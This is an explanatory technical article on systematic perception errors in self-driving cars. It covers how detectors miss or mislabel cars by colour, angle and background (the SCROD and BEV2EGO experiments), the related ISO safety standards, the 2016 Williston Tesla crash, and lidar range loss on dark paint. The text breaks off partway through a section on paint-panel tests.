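# Systematic Failure Triggers in the Perception Systems of Self-Driving Cars

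## How a self-driving car perceives, and what makes a failure systematic

A self-driving car's perception system consists of the sensors and software that turn camera, lidar and radar data into a list of the objects, lanes and traffic signals around the car. It relies on trained models, which make mistakes. Many of these mistakes are scattered and brief, but some recur. For example, the software may miss a car of one colour, seen from one side, nearly every time it appears, yet detect almost every other car. A misdetection that recurs in most instances of a describable kind of scene is a systematic error, and the feature or combination of features that causes it is its trigger.

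Triggers include ordinary things, such as a person in an unexpected position or an unusual road layout, and patterns designed to mislead a model. Triggers are a safety problem because the failure usually lasts as long as the trigger stays in view. They are also hard to find because a rare trigger barely affects the average scores developers use to judge a model.

### One object, from sensor to manoeuvre

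Suppose a yellow car is crossing a junction forty metres ahead. A camera records it as a grid of brightness and colour values, with no direct measure of distance. Lidar sends out laser pulses, usually near-infrared, and times their reflections. Each returning pulse gives one point in space, and these points form a point cloud. The number of pulses that return depends partly on the car's reflectance, the share of light at that wavelength that its surface reflects. Radar uses radio waves and gives a coarser shape, but it measures speed directly.

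The detector, a trained model, then marks objects in this data with a box, a class and a confidence score. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) examines the components of one widely used family of camera detectors. A neural network first converts the pixels into feature maps, grids of numbers that encode edges, textures and shapes. The detector then lays a dense set of candidate boxes of different sizes and proportions over these maps. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, a detector called Faster R-CNN filters the candidates down to 1,000, while another, RetinaNet, keeps all 163,206. For each candidate, one small network adjusts the box to fit the object, and another scores every class and "background".

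The detector then discards boxes that score below a confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the best box around the yellow car scores 0.46 for "car", the detector outputs nothing there. A lower threshold would have kept this box, along with more boxes around things that are not cars.

Usually several boxes around one object pass the threshold, and the detector has to remove the duplicates. It ranks the boxes of each class by score and deletes any that overlaps a higher-ranked box too much. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

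IoU = area that both boxes share ÷ area that the two boxes cover together

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Duplicate removal typically deletes a box if its IoU with a higher-scoring box exceeds 0.5.

A detector can miss an object at any of these steps. Miller and colleagues distinguish five ways this happens: no candidate box covers the object, the adjustment moves a good box away from it, the classifier assigns it to another class, the classifier labels it "background", or duplicate removal discards a well-placed box because a badly placed one scored higher. The proportions of these failures differed considerably between standard benchmarks and images from robots, so a benchmark is a poor guide to why a detector will fail elsewhere. Both detectors are old designs. Many newer ones use learned queries instead of candidate boxes and have different internal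 steps, though they also output boxes, classes and scores.

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model component that merges camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects and richer numerical descriptions of the scene. Fusion helps most when the sensors fail for different reasons. For example, yellow paint that causes errors in a camera detector may not affect the lidar points.

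Tracking links an object's detections in successive frames into a single history, called a track. Stratil, Fent and colleagues (2025), in *To New Beginnings*, describe the usual method, in which a motion filter extrapolates each object's position and the next matching detection corrects the estimate. A track can therefore continue when the detector misses the object for a frame or two, but an object that is never detected never gets a track.

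In the classical design outlined in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a prediction module then forecasts where each tracked object will go over the next several seconds. The planner picks a path, and the controller converts it into steering, throttle and braking. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) notes that the interfaces between modules often carry only selected descriptors, such as position, velocity and acceleration, and that modular systems still lack a practical way to stop errors from accumulating along the chain. If the yellow car fell below the threshold and no other sensor detected it, the planner treats the junction as empty.

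Some developers replace these separate modules with an end-to-end system, which learns to map raw sensor data to a planned path. Stratil and colleagues name Wayve and NVIDIA among the companies that have adopted this approach. Without explicit perception outputs, a system is harder to validate, because a systematic error shows up as strange driving rather than as a missing bounding box. However, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded, and many systems described this way retain a good deal of structure. Waymo, for example, trains its components jointly but keeps objects as an explicit intermediate result, and a separate onboard layer checks the planned path.

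### Four kinds of misdetection

A detector can miss an object, give it the wrong class, put it in the wrong place, or report an object where there is none. Tests usually count a detection as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. That standard is lenient for driving, because a box of the right size placed a third of its length too far forward still has an IoU of 0.5. For a 4.5-metre car seen from above, that is an error of 1.5 metres, enough to put its front bumper in the wrong lane.

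The counting also groups errors that have different consequences on the road. A bus that the detector labels as a truck counts as both a missed bus and a false truck, although the planner will probably brake for either. *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for diagnosing detectors, divides errors more finely. According to Miller and colleagues, it adds categories for boxes with both the wrong class and the wrong location, and for duplicate detections of the same object. These categories describe the detector's output and can mislead engineers about the cause of an error. Miller and colleagues examined the detectors' internals and found that most of the errors *TIDE* classifies as location errors came from the classifier. The detector had produced a well-placed box but given it too low a score for the right class, so retraining the part that adjusts the boxes would have targeted the wrong component.

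Detection scores are also a poor measure of danger. Missing a car behind a fence lowers a detector's benchmark score as much as missing a car in the lane ahead, which is one reason *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* can describe detection metrics as only weakly related to planning.

### Random and systematic error

Conditional probability distinguishes random from systematic errors. Let P(failure) be the share of all images on which the detector fails, and P(failure | attributes) the share within a subgroup, meaning all images that have a given set of attributes in common, such as showing a yellow sports car from the side. If failures were purely random, they would not depend on the attributes, and the two probabilities would be equal. An error is systematic when P(failure | attributes) is high even though P(failure) is low.

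In a hypothetical test set of 1,000,000 images, 100 belong to one subgroup. The detector fails on 95 of those and on 1% of the rest.

| Images | Number | Failures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| All others | 999,900 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 | 1.01% |

If the subgroup had failed at the ordinary rate, the total would have been 10,000 failures, or 1.00%. The systematic error adds 94 failures, but chance alone moves the count in a set of this size by about 100 either way, so nobody could infer the problem from the overall rate. A smaller test set of 10,000 randomly chosen images would have more than a one-in-three chance of including no member of the subgroup.

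The two kinds of error also differ in how long they last on the road. If successive frames were independent, a detector with a 1% error rate would miss an object in five frames in a row about once in ten billion attempts. With a 95% error rate, it would do so 77% of the time. Real frames are not independent, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show why tracking can handle a stray miss and not a trigger.

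Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, give a formal definition. For a classifier f and a subgroup z they compute

R(z) = R_f(z) − R_B(z)

where R_f(z) is the classifier's expected loss on the subgroup and R_B(z) is the loss that even an ideal classifier would incur, because some images are truly ambiguous. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, R_f(z) is simply P(failure | z). Subtracting the baseline keeps out cases that no model could get right, such as a distant shape that might be a van or a truck. No fixed cut-off marks where a systematic error begins. Metzen and colleagues rank the subgroups by R(z) and take those at the top, provided the value is high enough.

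They also require that the subgroup make sense to a human. Without this condition the definition would be empty, since anyone can collect the images on which a model failed and report a failure rate of 100%. *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023) applies the same idea to detectors. In its generated street scenes, for certain combinations of attributes, detectors missed the vehicle or labeled it a boat, bench, bed or train.

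A failure that is rare in the test data can be common elsewhere, because the mix of scenes varies from place to place. Suppose the subgroup in the table is a type of taxi, and the car moves to a city where one image in twenty shows such a taxi. With the same model and the same failure rate for each group, the overall error rate rises from 1.01% to 5.7%.

### Failures in which nothing is broken

Much of automotive safety engineering deals with parts that malfunction. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the first part of the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems malfunction. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* restates the standard's term "fault" as an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail. The standard deals with both random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing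 out, and systematic failures, such as those caused by a programming mistake. A systematic failure follows deterministically from its cause, according to the chip maker Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*. Only a change in design or procedure removes it, and a duplicate component does not help because it behaves the same way.

A systematic error in perception has those properties too. Two identical cameras that feed the same detector will both miss the yellow car. But the system may have no fault as ISO 26262 defines the term, because the camera works, the program runs as written, and the model is the one that training produced.

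*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448; ISO, 2022), now due for revision, addresses this remaining class of hazards. ISO calls the weakness behind such a hazard a functional insufficiency. It may lie in the specification, for example if an uncommon road sign was left out, or in performance, for example if a sensor's range is limited. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that activates the insufficiency and starts a reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the perception software, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake.

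A trigger causes harm only if one component's wrong output affects the behaviour of the whole vehicle, the surroundings make that behaviour dangerous, and nobody regains control in time. ISO distinguishes insufficiencies that lead directly to hazardous behaviour from those that do so only in combination with weaknesses in other components. It also calls a triggering condition "potential" until someone has established that it can start such a reaction. Many laboratory results on isolated detectors identify only potential triggering conditions, because they show a wrong output but not a wrong manoeuvre.

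Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, describe two ways a perception system can fail. In the first, a physical condition degrades the sensor signal. Fog, for example, scatters light and reduces the image's contrast, so the features needed to recognise an object disappear. In the second, the sensor data is good but the object itself is hard to recognise. They attribute the 2016 crash of a Tesla into a tractor-trailer to this second kind of failure, since the trailer was white against a bright sky. They also tested 20 potential triggering conditions on a self-driving sweeping vehicle, and eight produced risky behaviour. They deliberately chose worst cases, so the result does not estimate risk in ordinary traffic, but it does show that such conditions can affect the behaviour of a complete vehicle.

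The border between the standards is partly a convention. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but it treats them separately because they call for different measures. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue that developers too often exempt a perception module from scrutiny because ISO 26262 puts it in the lowest risk class, although the module can misjudge a road even when its hardware and software have no faults. They recommend also analysing such modules under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles.

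ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). The subgroup in the table starts out as hazardous and unknown. Once it is found, it becomes a known hazard, and engineers can modify the system or restrict its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to operate.

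### Accidental and designed triggers

An adversary can also create a trigger by designing a pattern to make a perception model fail. This is called an adversarial pattern, or a patch when it is printed or stuck on an object. Like an accidental trigger, it works repeatedly, and it exploits the tendencies of a particular model.

Experiments show that accidental triggers depend on the model. Metzen and colleagues generated 400 pictures for each of several subgroups of minivans and ran several image classifiers on them. All the models mostly recognised plain minivans, but VGG16 tended to classify one rare subgroup as snowplows, ViT-L/32 another as pickups, and ResNet50 a third as police vans. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) shows the same for detectors. One detector finds an object that another misses, and in the published examples, changing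 a single attribute, such as colour, restored detection. These are selected examples on generated images, and they don't give a failure rate for real traffic. They do imply that a list of triggers applies to one version of one model, and that retraining can remove triggers or add new ones.

Engineers look for accidental triggers in recorded or simulated scenes, among things that could plausibly occur. An attacker instead adjusts a pattern step by step until the model fails, and the result need not resemble anything on the road. The two methods can be similar. Metzen and colleagues describe their search, which tries many scene descriptions and keeps those that make the classifier fail, as a kind of adversarial attack carried out in words.

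How likely a trigger is to appear on the road is a separate question. Developers can estimate the frequency of yellow sports cars by counting them, at least where they have driven. The frequency of a patch depends on whether someone has a reason to make one and put it up, and past mileage is little help in estimating that. ISO 21448 accordingly leaves out cybersecurity threats, and ISO refers attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. It is less clear which standard should cover a sticker on a road sign, since the attacker never touches the car's computers.

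## Why a vehicle's colour, angle and background change what a camera detector reports

A camera detector works from pixel values, which change with a car's paint, viewing angle, distance and surroundings. Yellow paint does not change a car's shape, and people still recognise the car easily, but a detector has to be trained to ignore such irrelevant differences. This training depends entirely on the examples in the training data. Where examples are scarce, an irrelevant feature can determine whether the detector outputs "car", "motorcycle" or nothing.

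### Combinations missing from the training data

Suppose a developer trains a detector on 100,000 pictures of cars. Of these, 2% show yellow cars, 3% sports cars, 10% cars seen exactly from the side, 10% cars in front of a plain grey surface, and 20% cars that are small in the frame. Each attribute appears in at least 2,000 pictures. If the attributes occur independently, the expected number of pictures with all five is

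100,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.12

The set therefore probably contains no such picture, and the developer would need about 83 million pictures to expect 100 with this combination. Real attributes are not independent, so some combinations are more common than this calculation suggests and others are rarer. For example, buyers choose yellow more often for sports cars than for vans.

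The settings for a single artificial car in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* include 11 colours, five body types, 19 angles, seven image scales and six backgrounds. These give 43,890 combinations, not counting changes in the car's position on the road.

Most gaps in the training data cause no errors. A detector trained on yellow vans and red sports cars will usually recognise a yellow sports car, because wheels, windows and outlines produce similar features in all of them. But if a combination missing from the training data produces features closer to those of a motorcycle, the detector may misclassify the car, because training included no labelled example of that combination to correct the error.

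### Shortcuts, surroundings and size

A detector learns to use whatever cues in its training pictures reduce its errors, including cues that merely accompany an object. Relying on such cues is called shortcut learning. In street photographs, cars usually stand on asphalt, with a dark shadow underneath and other vehicles nearby, so all of these help to predict a car. According to *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, such shortcuts can raise accuracy on familiar data but often fail on unfamiliar data and rare cases. A benchmark collected in the same way as the training pictures contains the same cues, so it won't reveal the problem.

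The background can affect a detection even if the bounding box fits the car tightly, because each number in a detector's feature maps summarises a patch of the image that often extends past the car's outline. The surroundings are often useful, for example when a distant car is only a few dozen pixels wide and the road beneath it is good evidence that it is a car.

A simplified calculation shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a detector combines two independent pieces of evidence by multiplying odds:

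odds of "car" = odds from the shape × odds from the surroundings

At close range, the vehicle's shape favours "car" by 1,000 to 1, but far away it does so by only 10 to 1. A road background is neutral, while a plain blue one favours some other object by 20 to 1.

| Scene | Odds from shape | Odds from surroundings | Odds of "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, on a road | 1,000:1 | 1:1 | 1,000:1 |
| Near, against blue | 1,000:1 | 1:20 | 50:1 |
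| Far, on a road | 10:1 | 1:1 | 10:1 |
| Far, against blue | 10:1 | 1:20 | 1:2 |

The detector identifies the car correctly when only the distance or only the background is unfavourable, but fails when both are. It would therefore pass tests that vary one attribute at a time. Real detectors don't perform this calculation explicitly and their cues are not independent, but they do combine many weak pieces of evidence and compare the result with a threshold or a rival class. When other evidence for a car is already weak, an unusual colour can be enough to make the detector miss or misclassify it.

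A camera captures less detail of a vehicle that is farther away. An object of width W at distance Z spans about f × W ÷ Z pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, f is about 1,660. A 4.5-metre car seen from the side at 50 metres is then about 150 pixels wide. Seen from behind, the same car is 1.8 metres wide and spans 60 pixels, so turning a car changes both its outline and how much detail the camera captures. Doubling the distance halves the car's width and height in pixels, leaving a quarter of the area.

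A planner needs to receive a detection while the object is still fairly small in the image. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate that a vehicle travelling at 48 km/h with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. They tested five detectors, mainly in simulation, and found that adverse conditions reduced performance more at greater distances, and that performance dropped when obstructions and bad weather occurred together. Their target was a stop sign, so the results support the general pattern but don't give a failure rate for detecting cars.

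### The SCROD experiments

Testing the effect of colour requires pictures that are identical except for colour, and photographers rarely produce them. Image generators don't solve the problem on their own either. When Valentyn Boreiko, Matthias Hein and Jan Hendrik Metzen asked one called Stable Diffusion for a blue sports car at a set angle on a grey background, it got the angle wrong, cropped the car and confused the car's colour with the background's. In 2023 they therefore built SCROD, short for Segment, Control, Rotate, Outpaint, Detect, which uses a different model for each attribute:

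1. A segmentation model cuts a car out of a real photograph taken from the side.
2. An edge detector reduces the car to a line drawing. An image generator then paints a new car over the lines, following a text such as "new green sports car".
3. A second cut removes the new background, and a model called Zero-1-to-3 draws the car from a chosen angle. Another model increases the resolution.
4. The program shrinks the car and moves it to the chosen position.
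5. The program either leaves a plain background or has a generator paint a scene around the car, which is called outpainting. Existing generators tended to extend the car beyond its outline, so the researchers fine-tuned one on 19,721 images from COCO, a general collection of photographs, and BDD100K, a collection of driving images.

The finished picture then goes to the detector. The listed times for these steps add up to about 50 seconds per picture on one A100, a data-centre chip.

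Their first experiment used 11 plain background colours and 16 random seeds per setting. A seed fixes a generator's random choices, so 16 seeds give 16 versions of the same setting, and an error in all of them is unlikely to come from one bad image. They chose the three most accurate detectors in torchvision, a public software library. These were FCOS and newer versions of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, which they call FasterRCNN2 and RetinaNet2. They also report results for a small and a large YOLOv5 model, YOLOv5n and YOLOv5x6.

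The table gives the error rate and most common wrong label for each of the five published combinations. An angle of 0 degrees is the original side view, and −90 degrees turns the car end-on. A shrink factor of 6 reduces width and height to a sixth, leaving one thirty-sixth of the pixels.

| Setting | YOLOv5n | FCOS | RetinaNet2 | FasterRCNN2 | YOLOv5x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow sports car on grey, 0°, factor 2 | 94% motorcycle | 31% motorcycle | 100% motorcycle | 0% | 50% motorcycle |
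| Pink smart car on any colour, −90°, factor 2 | 100% truck | 100% train | 55% truck | 19% kite | 38% truck |
| Sports car of any colour on grey, −50°, factor 6 | 70% airplane | 50% kite | 4% airplane | 100% airplane | 0% |
| Sedan of any colour on blue, 0°, factor 6 | 100% airplane | 8% clock | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Black sports car on blue, −90°, any size | 98% airplane | 90% mouse | 96% mouse | 94% kite | 83% giraffe |
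| Average over all settings | 59% | 30% | 17% | 27% | 7% |

For the yellow sports car, RetinaNet2 was wrong in all 16 pictures and FasterRCNN2 in none. For the tiny sports car at −50 degrees, the results were nearly reversed. The rows for that car and the sedan don't specify a colour, so size, angle and background were enough to cause errors.

The background may influence which wrong label a detector gives. Aeroplanes and kites usually appear against a blue or grey sky in photographs, and the detectors often gave these labels to small cars on blue or grey backgrounds. Shortcut learning would produce that pattern, but nobody examined the detectors' internals to confirm it, and it doesn't explain the "mouse" and "giraffe" labels.

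A second experiment used painted scenes, keeping the picture of the car fixed and varying only the background, again with 16 seeds. RetinaNet2 misclassified a pink coupe in a stormy city in 15 of 16 pictures and FCOS did so in all 16, usually as a bus. Recolouring the coupe black restored the label "car". Both detectors also labelled an orange smart car on a rainy lawn as a truck or a bus in every picture until the researchers made it black. FasterRCNN2 made no errors on either car.

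Other errors depended on angle and size. FCOS labelled a purple coupe on a foggy street as a suitcase in all 16 pictures at −80 degrees, but as a car in all 16 at −70 degrees. It labelled a purple SUV on a foggy beach as a bus every time at a shrink factor of 4.5, but recognised it in 13 of 16 pictures at a factor of 2. The researchers did not vary the colour in either test, so these errors can't be attributed to purple, and a white coupe at −80 degrees might also have been labelled as a suitcase.

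The pink coupe's colour, size, angle and setting together led the detector to mistake it for a bus. Recolouring the car showed that pink was necessary for the error at that size, from that angle and in that setting. To show that pink was sufficient, the researchers would have had to find the same error in pink coupes at other sizes and angles.

### What disagreement between detectors proves

*Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* attributes the errors on its artificial pictures to the detectors rather than to badly drawn cars, because the errors occur mostly in a single detector. If the pictures didn't look like cars, every detector should fail on them. FasterRCNN2 recognised the yellow sports car in all 16 pictures, so they must contain enough information to identify a car.

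That argument rules out a picture that doesn't show a car, but not a faint flaw in the image, such as an unnatural texture, that causes an error in RetinaNet2 and not in FasterRCNN2. Such an error would never occur on a road. The researchers also selected the published combinations partly because the three main detectors gave different results on them, so the table can't show how often their results differ.

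Results from the two YOLOv5 models weaken the argument further. YOLOv5n mislabelled the yellow sports car in 15 of 16 pictures, YOLOv5x6 in eight and FCOS in five, and "motorcycle" was the most common wrong label for all three. Four of the five detectors therefore shared this error to some degree. All five failed on the black sports car in 83% to 98% of pictures, so by the researchers' own reasoning, those pictures may really be poor.

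The results for end-on views may be less reliable because SCROD starts from a side view, so at −90 degrees Zero-1-to-3 has to generate the front or back of a car that the photograph never showed. The images of the pink smart car at −90 degrees and the purple coupe at −80 both rely heavily on this generated detail, and the switch between "suitcase" and "car" over ten degrees may partly reflect how Zero-1-to-3 drew the car. The yellow sports car at 0 degrees is stronger evidence because the original photograph shows that side.

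The 16 pictures of the yellow sports car also appear to show the same recoloured car, since the seeds in the plain-background test varied the rotation step. If the pictures were independent, a detector with RetinaNet2's average error rate of 17% would fail on all 16 about once in two trillion attempts, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The result shows a reliable error on one artificial yellow sports car, but it provides little evidence about yellow sports cars of other makes.

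All five detectors were general-purpose models with the 80 everyday classes of COCO, which include suitcases, kites and giraffes, rather than specialised driving detectors. A driving detector with a dozen classes could not output "suitcase". Given the same purple coupe, it might output "car" or "truck", or give every class a low score and miss the vehicle. The researchers conclude from the averages that detectors cope well with the artificial pictures. That is fair for YOLOv5x6, which was wrong 7% of the time, but hard to accept for YOLOv5n, which was wrong 59% of the time.

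### Colour across a larger set of scenes

BEV2EGO, a 2024 method by the same three researchers, extends SCROD to scenes with several cars and gives a better idea of how much colour matters on average. The researchers used it to generate 1,200 two-car scenes with randomly chosen colours, angles and backgrounds. They tested ten detection models, two of which, OneFormer and Mask2Former, were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of real driving images.

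Each scene's error score is 100% minus the detector's median confidence in "car", for a box with an IoU of at least 0.5, across nine generated versions of the scene. A higher score is worse. The hardest and easiest colours for four of the five body types, by average score over the ten models, were as follows.

| Body type | Hardest colour | Easiest colour |
|---|---|---|
| Coupe | Brown, 27.0 | Red, 19.1 |
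| Sedan | White, 38.1 | Blue, 18.0 |
| Sports car | Black, 39.8 | Red and blue, 26.1 |
| SUV | Orange, 28.9 | Blue, 18.1 |

Colour clearly affects the score, which is more than twice as high for white sedans as for blue ones. But *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* reports that no colour is best or worst for every body type. Yellow sports cars scored 30.7, fifth hardest of the 11 colours. Pink and purple coupes, the subjects of SCROD's most striking examples, scored 19.6 and 19.5. Only red coupes were easier, and black coupes, the colour that removed the error in SCROD, were harder at 24.2. The SCROD examples alone therefore give the wrong impression of these colours' average effect.

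Training on driving images didn't remove the dependence on colour. OneFormer's score for sedans ranged from 4.4 for grey to 22.4 for white, and Mask2Former's score for coupes ranged from 7.0 for grey to 28.7 for blue. Among coupes, OneFormer scored lowest on brown ones rather than grey.

Averaged over the ten models, highways were the hardest of six backgrounds for coupes, sports cars and smart cars, although only narrowly for sports cars, while beaches were the hardest for sedans. These results do not fit well with the simple explanation that detectors use a road setting as a shortcut for recognising cars, because a highway should then make detection easier. All the scenes contained a road, so the test compares only the road's surroundings and cannot show what happens when the road is missing.

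These averages are uncertain because two cars in each of 1,200 scenes, divided among 55 combinations of colour and body type, give only about 44 cars per combination. With so few, chance differences in angle and overlap could easily move a score by several points. White was the hardest sedan colour for seven of the ten models, which might reflect a real shared weakness or a badly drawn white sedan. The researchers compared artificial pictures with real ones only for the effect of one car hiding another.

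### Colour on real images

Direct tests of paint colour on real images are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026, and tests with a driving-specific detector are harder still to find. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how flashing emergency lights disturb driver-assistance cameras, includes a small colour test. Its researchers parked a white and a silver Toyota RAV4, a yellow Fiat Panda and a red Peugeot 207 five metres from a phone camera in the dark, each with emergency lights flashing on the roof. Faster R-CNN's confidence rose and fell in time with the lights, about 1.3 times a second, for all four cars.

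This shows that the lights disturb detection of cars in several colours. It can't isolate the effect of paint, because the lights were on in every video and only the two Toyotas were the same model. In further tests with a grey Ford Fiesta and the lights on, Faster R-CNN's confidence was steadiest at one of five camera angles. Its average confidence was highest at ten metres, where the car filled 7% of the frame, and lower at both three and 30 metres. Glare overwhelmed the image at close range and hid the car from farther away, so size alone doesn't explain the drop at 30 metres.

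Other recent studies measure how well models identify a car's colour, which is a different task from detecting the car. In *YOLO for Knowledge Extraction from Vehicle Images* (2025), the best model identified the colour correctly for 85% of vehicles. *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios* (2026) cites recent findings that colour labels can be unreliable even when the vehicle is visible.

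Those results matter to anyone who wants to look for colour triggers in recorded driving data, because a program would first have to sort the cars by colour. Suppose 1% of cars are yellow, the program labels 85% of cars of each colour correctly, and its errors are spread evenly across ten other colours. Only 36% of the cars it labels yellow would then be yellow. If the detector missed 95% of yellow cars and 1% of all others, the measured miss rate for cars labelled yellow would be 35%. The effect would be even harder to see for a combination of several attributes, each with its own labelling errors.

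### The Williston crash

The best-known crash attributed to a vehicle's colour happened on 7 May 2016 near Williston, Florida. A Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) hit the side of a semitrailer that was turning left across its path, and passed underneath. The car's driver died. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was controlling steering and speed, and the car did not brake. Tesla said the system had failed to perceive the white trailer against a brightly lit sky, and Xing and colleagues accept this explanation.

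Tesla proposed low contrast as the cause, which is a different mechanism from the one behind the pink coupe. If the trailer and the sky produce almost the same pixel values, the edge between them disappears from the image, and no amount of training on white trailers can restore it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) confirms that the car's data contained no sign that the automation had identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The weather was clear, the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem, which suggests that the sun did not dazzle the camera. The trailer may still have had low contrast with its background, because a sun behind the car would have lit the side of the trailer that faced the car. Investigators recovered no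 camera images of the crash, so nobody can measure how well the trailer stood out.

The design of the Tesla's emergency brake could explain why it did not act, regardless of the trailer's colour. *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), an investigation report by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), states that the brake acted only if camera and radar agreed, and that both were designed to prevent rear-end collisions. The camera's classifier relied on a large set of images of vehicles from behind, in which the side of a trailer did not count as a true target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, but the truck was crossing. Even if the camera had recognised the trailer, the brake would not have acted without the radar's agreement.

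NHTSA also tested a 2015 Tesla and a 2015 Mercedes on a track. Both avoided a collision in most of the rear-end tests, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle that crossed or turned across its path. The agency surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none had designed the emergency brakes in its cars up to model year 2016 to respond to crossing traffic. The agency found no defect. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said Tesla's system had "worked as designed" but gave the driver far too much leeway to stop paying attention, BloombergNEF reported. The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on the automation.

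Low contrast may still have contributed, since nobody repeated the approach with a dark trailer. But the system had trouble detecting crossing trailers of any colour, and the angle probably mattered most, because the camera saw the side of a vehicle and its training had concentrated on the rear. Under ISO 21448, this would be a functional insufficiency. A later crash is also evidence against the bright sky as a general explanation. According to the NTSB, a Tesla Model 3 hit another semitrailer crossing a Florida highway, in Delray Beach, at 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, before sunrise.

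## Why dark paint can hide a car from lidar

If a car's paint reflects too little of the laser pulse back to the lidar sensor, the sensor records no point there, and retraining the detector can't recover the missing measurement. This failure occurs earlier than when a camera detector receives an image of a yellow car but mistakes it for a motorcycle. The evidence comes from tests on paint panels, small objects and a few whole cars, and the results are mixed. The Williston crash is not evidence of this problem, because the Tesla's emergency brake relied on a camera and radar rather than lidar.

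### How reflectance limits range

Automotive lidars typically use near-infrared light, at wavelengths of 905 or 1,550 nanometres. Ordinary black paint contains carbon black, a soot-like pigment that absorbs near-infrared as well as visible light. *Unsettled Topics Concerning Coating Detection by LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles* (Porcel Magnusson, 2021) reports that dark colours can absorb as much as 95% of a lidar's light, leaving as little as 5% to reflect.

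For a matt surface that fills the laser beam, the returned power is

P = C × ρ × cos α ÷ R²

where ρ is the surface's reflectance, R is its distance, α is the angle by which it is turned away from the beam, and C is a constant for the sensor. *LR-SGS* (2026), a paper on reconstructing street scenes, uses this formula to work out reflectance from lidar data. A matt surface scatters light in all directions, so at twice the distance the receiver catches a quarter as much.

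The sensor registers a point only if P exceeds a minimum, P_min, which separates real returns from noise. Setting P equal to P_min gives the maximum range:

R_max = √(C × ρ × cos α ÷ P_min)

Maximum range is therefore proportional to the square root of reflectance. If a lidar can detect a surface with 80% reflectance at up to 200 metres, it can detect one with 5% reflectance at up to 200 × √(5 ÷ 80) = 50 metres. The table shows the same calculation for other matt surfaces.

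| Reflectance | Range, surface facing the sensor | Range, surface turned by 60° |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 m | 141 m |
| 50% | 158 m | 112 m |
| 10% | 71 m | 50 m |
| 5% | 50 m | 35 m |
| 1.4% | 26 m | 19 m |

By this calculation, dark paint delays detection but doesn't prevent it. A vehicle approaching a parked car at 100 km/h takes 5.4 seconds to get from 200 metres away to 50 metres away, which leaves 1.8 seconds before it hits the car. Vassilev and colleagues estimate that 50 metres is not quite enough to stop on wet asphalt even from 50 km/h.

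The angle of a surface matters more when it is glossy. *InvRGB+L* (2025) compared lidar scans of a glossy whiteboard and a matt wall. The whiteboard returned a strong signal only where the beam hit it head-on, while the wall returned roughly the same signal everywhere. A car's clear coat acts partly like the whiteboard. With a typical refractive index of about 1.5, it reflects about 4% of a head-on pulse as a mirror would, and the rest enters the paint, where carbon black absorbs most of it. If the panel is turned 10 degrees away from the lidar, the mirror-like reflection is deflected by 20 degrees and misses a sensor 50 metres away by about 18 metres. A glossy black door can therefore return a usable signal when it faces the lidar and almost none when it doesn't.

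Block, Hays and colleagues (2022) say in *Improvement of Black Car Paint for Enhanced Visibility to LiDAR Systems* that black cars can become invisible to lidar in certain orientations. But a car should rarely disappear completely at close range, because some part of its curved body usually faces the sensor, and its number plates and lamp reflectors return light strongly.

### Tests on panels and small objects

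The most systematic paint test comes from Singapore, where Lee, Hibbard and colleagues used three lidar models to test 13 panels with paints common on the country's vehicles (*White paper on LiDAR performance against selected Automotive Paints*, 2023). Darker paints generally gave lower intensity, the number a lidar reports for the strength of each return.

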